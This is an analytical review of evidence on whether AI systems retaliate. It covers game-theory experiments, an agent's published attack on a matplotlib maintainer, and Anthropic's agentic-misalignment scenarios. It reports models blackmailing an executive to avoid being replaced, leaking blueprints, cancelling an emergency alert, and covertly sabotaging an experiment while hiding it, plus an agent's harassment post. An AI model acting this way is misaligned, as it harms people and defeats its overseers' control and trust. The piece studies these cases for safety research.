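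His 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* gives a reason to doubt that reading is enough. He argued against the idea that an AI raised kindly would grow up kind, as a child might. A response that depends on circumstances needs more machinery than one that doesn't. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs a way to sense the cold and a connection from that sensor to its fur, whereas an animal that is always furry needs neither. Children have inherited the machinery that lets kindness affect them. A machine without it would not respond to kindness as a child does, and for the same reason it should not respond to a punch as a person does.

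Learning to imitate human writing can give a model at least some of the machinery for retaliation. To predict what an insulted character will do, the model has to register the insult, keep track of who delivered it, and connect it to what the character does next. Training favors whatever weights do this well, and the result need not resemble anything in a human brain. Predicting a character's revenge is different from taking revenge, but once developers have turned the model into an agent, the same machinery could affect what it does when someone treats it badly.

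### Retaliation in games

Researchers can test for a conditional response by having language models play games. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a prompt gave the rules, the history of play and the number of rounds, usually ten. Neutral letters replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect". Affonso measured how often each model cooperated when its opponent had cooperated in the previous round, and how often when its opponent had defected, pooling results across the cooperation games.

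| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection | Affonso's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| **GPT-4.1** | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 62.8% | 0.4% | Grudge-holder |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
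| **LLaMA 3.3 70B** | 14.3% | 22.2% | None of these |

For most models in the table, the opponent's last move had a very large effect on what the model did next. GPT-5 Nano hardly responded to it, and since it almost never cooperated, it had little cooperation to withdraw.

These rates don't establish that any model holds a grudge. Perfect tit for tat never cooperates straight after a defection either, and it holds no grudge. To test for one, Affonso would have to measure how a model treats an opponent who defected several rounds ago and has cooperated since, but these rates depend only on the opponent's previous move. GPT-4.1 also forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro, yet only the Gemini model counts as a grudge-holder. Gemini 3 Pro always defected in the tenth and last round, which partly explains its lower rate of cooperation after the opponent cooperated. A model with no grudge that cooperated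 with a fully cooperative partner in every round but the last would return cooperation in eight of nine cases, or 89%.

An illustration in the paper describes Claude Opus 4.6 as a model that "cooperates after betrayal" and shows a sample reply in which it cooperates although its opponent has just defected twice. The model did so in only 4.5% of opportunities, so the sample is an exception. The estimates for Opus and the other most capable models are also less precise than the size of the study suggests, because each played only one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

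All 25 models had learned from human text, but their overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Humans cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round versions of the game. Training on human text evidently doesn't determine how a model will play. Affonso attributes the differences mainly to the developers' later training, although comparing finished models can't isolate the cause. The models' training text also includes game theory, so a model that plays something like tit for tat may be applying a strategy from that material rather than imitating human anger.

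A model that defects after a defection may not be retaliating. Defecting is also the higher-scoring move against a player who seems likely to defect again, so a model with no tendency to punish would make the same choice. In a better test, punishing would lower the punisher's score and bring no later benefit.

### Paying to punish

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. In each round, one player divided 30 points with another, either equally or keeping up to 20. An observer with 10 points could then give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The victim got nothing back, and every round involved new players, so punishing could not improve anyone's later behaviour towards the observer. The main comparison used 1,017 simulated observers for each model and 1,017 human participants,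 each making 60 such decisions.

The models punished far more than the humans did. Their odds of punishing were 34.8 times the human odds for GPT-3.5, 11.7 times for o3-mini and 44.9 times for DeepSeek-R1. If humans punished half the time, these models would punish about 97%, 92% and 98% of the time. The paper's two figures for DeepSeek-V3 contradict each other. Humans punished more as the division became more unequal. The models punished much more at a split of 16 to 14 than at an equal split, and their rate stayed high at more unequal splits.

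The models were also less sensitive than humans to the cost of punishing. On a measure of how strongly cost reduced punishment, humans scored 0.286, o3-mini 0.229, DeepSeek-R1 0.182 and DeepSeek-V3 0.091, while GPT-3.5 punished more as the cost rose. This resembles the failure in Yudkowsky's footnote, in which an AI picks up a human response from its reading without the human sense of proportion. The two models built to reason step by step, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost than the others, which gives some support to his view that a better thinker would weigh the consequences.

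Asking the observers to rate their feelings on a numerical scale made punishment more likely in both humans and models. Liu and colleagues argue that the models therefore can't have merely inherited the pattern from their training text, but the inference is weak. People who write about how angry they are may well be more likely to then describe punishing someone, and a model that predicts human text well would reproduce that connection.

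The study is also limited as evidence about retaliation because the observers were punishing on someone else's behalf, not for harm they had suffered themselves. In addition, each simulated observer was told to play a particular human participant, with that person's age, gender and scores on psychological tests, including one for sensitivity to injustice. The results show that models readily produce costly punishment when they play a person, but this is weaker evidence about what they would do as themselves.

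### When the offender apologises

Newer models respond to more than the last move. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had gone. In the relevant cases, one copy had exploited the other and received no penalty, while the victim received 10 penalty points. Each copy could send an apology, and each chose its next move after reading the other's message.

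After the exploiter apologised, the victim cooperated in about 76% of cases for Claude, 66% for GPT-5.5, 46% for Gemini and 21% for Mistral. Without an apology, Claude's rate was 46%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they exploited someone, so they had too few cases without an apology to compare. The models chose when to apologise, so Claude's figures do not prove that the apology caused the difference.

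In a second experiment, the exploiter could also take over some of the victim's penalty points. When it did, the victim cooperated in all 29 cases with GPT-5.5, all 8 with Gemini, 6 of 14 with Claude and 1 of 30 with Mistral. An exploited copy of Mistral thus nearly always defected against an opponent that had both apologised and taken over some of its points. Even this may have been self-protection, since many of the Mistral exploiters went on to defect again.

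Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both this study and Affonso's. It cooperated after 0.4% of defections in Affonso's games and after roughly 46% here, when an apology came first. The studies also used different payoffs and opponents, so the apology may explain only part of the gap, but a model whose behaviour varies this much between settings does not have a fixed reflex to retaliate. In one exchange, an exploited copy of Gemini proposed mutual cooperation and warned, "If you keep choosing OptionA [defection], I will have to switch to OptionA." Both copies cooperated in the next round.

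## Have AI systems struck back at people?

In a prisoner's dilemma, the worst a model can do is cost another player some points. An agent that can send emails or publish on the web can do more damage, and a few have attacked or threatened people who stood in their way. Four questions help to decide whether such a case is retaliation:

1. Had the person already harmed the AI, or at least set back what it was doing?
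2. Did the AI's response harm that person?
3. Did the response serve some other goal, such as keeping the AI running?
4. Did the AI's instructions, or the character someone had given it, invite the response?

The best evidence of spontaneous retaliation would be a response that harmed the offender, gained the AI nothing and had no encouragement from anyone.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then researched him and posted a 1,100-word attack on him to its blog, as Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

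Matplotlib requires a human to take part in any new code contribution, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners to practice on. Shambaugh had spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken him to make the change. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI agent wrote and published hit piece*, the post defended the agent's code, belittled Shambaugh's work and accused him of discriminating against AI. The agent linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code and later published an apology. Shambaugh used the agent's public activity records to show that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and had published the post eight hours into that period. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

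The agent's operator came forward anonymously several days later and called the project a social experiment. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work on a computer with little supervision, and the operator switched it between models from several companies. Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about the work. When it asked about comments on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only that it "should act more professional".

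An OpenClaw agent takes its personality from a text file called SOUL.md. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down", followed by "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". Other lines encouraged it to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech. The file didn't mention revenge, and it included an instruction to favor "charm over cruelty".

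The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" was added. Nobody has established who wrote the line. If the agent did, it gave itself a general tendency to resist opposition, something like the reflex that Yudkowsky thought an AI would decline to install. But the instruction in the same passage was to push back only "when necessary".

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without its operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. His evidence for autonomy is the speed of the work, the apology and the lack of further attacks, which would be odd behaviour for a troll. But the operator is anonymous, nobody has logs of the operator's exchanges with the agent, and the personality file could be made up. Notebookcheck found that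 most Reddit users doubted the agent had acted alone.

Shambaugh thinks the answer makes little difference to the public danger, since harassment has become easy and hard to trace either way. But it matters a lot for the question of whether AIs retaliate spontaneously. Even his 75% estimate includes the possibility that the operator wrote a combative character and then gave it little attention, so the probability of an attack that nobody encouraged must be lower.

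The rejection was a setback for the agent rather than an injury, but the attack did harm Shambaugh, who had rejected its code. The attack also had a practical purpose, which *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. Shambaugh called it an "autonomous influence operation" (quoted in The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*). An attack meant only to punish him would have looked much the same from the outside. Shambaugh was neither the agent's programmer nor its operator, and there is no sign that the agent retaliated against the operator who rebuked it.

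The post is some evidence against Yudkowsky's 2001 prediction that no AI would make self-justifying speeches. He had in mind speeches about humanity's obsolescence, whereas this agent complained of prejudice, as an aggrieved human contributor might. The post is more consistent with his worry that an AI might copy a human reaction without the human sense of proportion, since a public attack on a man's character is a large response to a rejected speed improvement.

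### Threats and blackmail

Three years earlier, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had threatened people who exposed its confidential instructions. In February 2023 Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published some of them, asked the chatbot what it thought of him. It called him a threat and wrote that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. This was a conditional threat to retaliate against someone who had already acted against it, but the chatbot had no means of carrying it out.

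Later experiments gave models the means to strike back. In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. Each model handled email for a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and was about to wipe it and replace it with another AI. The researchers made blackmail look like the only way to stop him. In the story, colleagues had already failed to change his mind, and nobody above him could be reached. In one run, Claude Opus 4 threatened to send details of the affair to his wife and the board unless he cancelled the wipe.

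The researchers varied whether Johnson planned to replace the model and whether the company's direction conflicted with a goal they had given the model, such as serving American interests. To test a goal conflict alone, they used another scenario, in which they guaranteed that the model would keep running and gave it the chance to leak military blueprints to a rival company that shared its goal. Each figure below comes from 100 runs.

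| Model | Blackmail: replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4** | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| **Grok 3 Beta** | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| **Claude Sonnet 3.7** | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| **GPT-4o** | 15% | 0% | 6% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run of one model leaked anything.

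The AI used Johnson's secret against him on the day he planned to shut it down, apparently to stop him rather than to take revenge. He had not yet done the harm, and the model offered to keep the secret if he called off the shutdown. Someone who wanted revenge would have no reason to make that offer. A few runs look more vindictive. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once told Johnson's wife about the affair, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once told the whole company, which left nothing to threaten him with. Even in those runs, the models' written reasoning was about preventing the replacement. Sonnet's reasoning was that a crisis at home might distract Johnson, and Gemini's was that the disclosure might destroy his credibility.

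In a more contrived scenario, Johnson was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert to the emergency services. Most of the ten models in that test canceled it in at least some runs. GPT-4.5 wrote in its reasoning that leaving him there would prevent the wipe.

Goal conflict is the best-supported motive for the leaks, because the models were in no danger when they leaked. GPT-4.1 leaked the blueprints in 99% of runs but never blackmailed Johnson over replacement alone. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him over replacement alone in 86% of runs, even though its successor had the same goals. That suggests something like self-preservation, although Anthropic could not say how much of the blackmail came from a drive to survive and how much from poor reasoning or suspicion of the set-up. None of the conditions tested for revenge. A researcher could test for it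 by making the replacement irreversible before the model learned of the affair, then seeing whether the model exposed Johnson anyway.

The rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, because the researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who explained that the aim was to get results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers. Forbidding the model to use personal affairs as leverage cut Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In another variant, the researchers told Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged to be a test, so the artificial setup may have lowered the rates as well as raised them.

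### Where the behaviour came from

A year later, Anthropic traced the blackmail mainly to a gap in its safety training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain that this training had consisted almost entirely of chat without tool use. When Claude 4 models had to act as agents, they fell back on what they had learned from human text. The researchers think the models treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI would in one, probably because of science fiction.

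Two findings support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. And after the team trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and new stories about well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a statement quoted in heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic blamed "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". Stories about evil AIs may have helped to shape some real ones, although Yudkowsky had earlier dismissed Hollywood's evil AIs as a poor guide to real machines. A model could learn to retaliate in the same way, from stories in which mistreated machines turn on their makers.

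Showing a model examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the evaluation. Haiku 4.5's zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model trained on scenarios much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues say that Sonnet 4.5, which trained on the same kind of scenarios, reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5.

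Sofroniew and colleagues found internal representations of emotion concepts that affect what a model does, according to *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026). Strengthening "desperation" and suppressing "calm" both contributed to blackmail under threat of shutdown, and to cheating on tests that the model kept failing. Both findings could hold even if the model feels nothing. Desperation is also a response to a danger ahead, so this evidence too fits self-protection better than revenge.

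A representation of being hurt would be closer to what retaliation requires. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) compared the internal activity of 25 open-weight models as they read sentences about pain and sentences about fear, sadness and other states. It found a pattern specific to pain in every model. The pattern responded when someone in a conversation harmed the model, but not when the model observed a user suffering.

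The researchers then added this pattern to the activity of Qwen 2.5 models and offered them buttons to press. The altered models chose to delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% for unaltered models. They did so even when the button offered nothing in return. This does not seem to be retaliation, because nobody had wronged the models and they chose to delete their own weights as well. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the pattern mainly weakens a model's usual avoidance of harm.

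### Under orders

If mistreatment tended to make models hit back, an experiment in which someone bullies them might show it. Pihlakas and Dagohoy ran a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment on 11 open models. In Milgram's study, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks, and 65% continued to the maximum shock despite their distress.

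Here the model had 12 buttons, each giving a stronger shock than the last. When it refused, a scripted experimenter insisted up to five times, and in half of the conditions the last demand included a threat to shut the model down. Many models expressed distress but carried on. In the condition closest to Milgram's, the average trial stopped at about the seventh button. Models gave the maximum shock in 800 of all 2,640 trials, or 30%. Three of the 11 models accounted for 615 of those 800, while Kimi K2.5 never gave the maximum shock. The shutdown threat seemed to have less effect than anything else the researchers varied.

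Pihlakas and Dagohoy describe no case of a model turning against the experimenter. But the models had little opportunity to do so, since they could only press the button or refuse, and add a comment. Under pressure, these models often complied or refused, but the experiment did not test what they would have done if they could have shocked the experimenter.

### An AI's own developers

No documented case is known of an AI system retaliating against the people who built it, and no published experiment appears to have been designed to test for it. In heise online's headline, Claude blackmails "software developers", but Johnson was an executive at a company that used the AI.

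The closest tests place a model inside a fictional version of its own developer. Lynch and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro work on an invented research project at Google DeepMind, where it had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. The project lead overruled it and restricted its right to post comments. Gemini interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. It had a grievance of sorts against an employee of its developer, but it acted to stop the experiment and did not attack her. Some of the other models also intervened, nearly always openly.

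The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a scenario in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked for an invented safety team at Anthropic and found signs that the company was hiding a serious risk in an upcoming model. Nobody had harmed the AI. It raised the matter with the team and then emailed a complaint to the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Records of real use are less informative. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case on how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it deceived people, but does not record whether the agent was responding to harm done to it. Most of the public cases come from AI companies' own reports, so METR cannot rule out worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.
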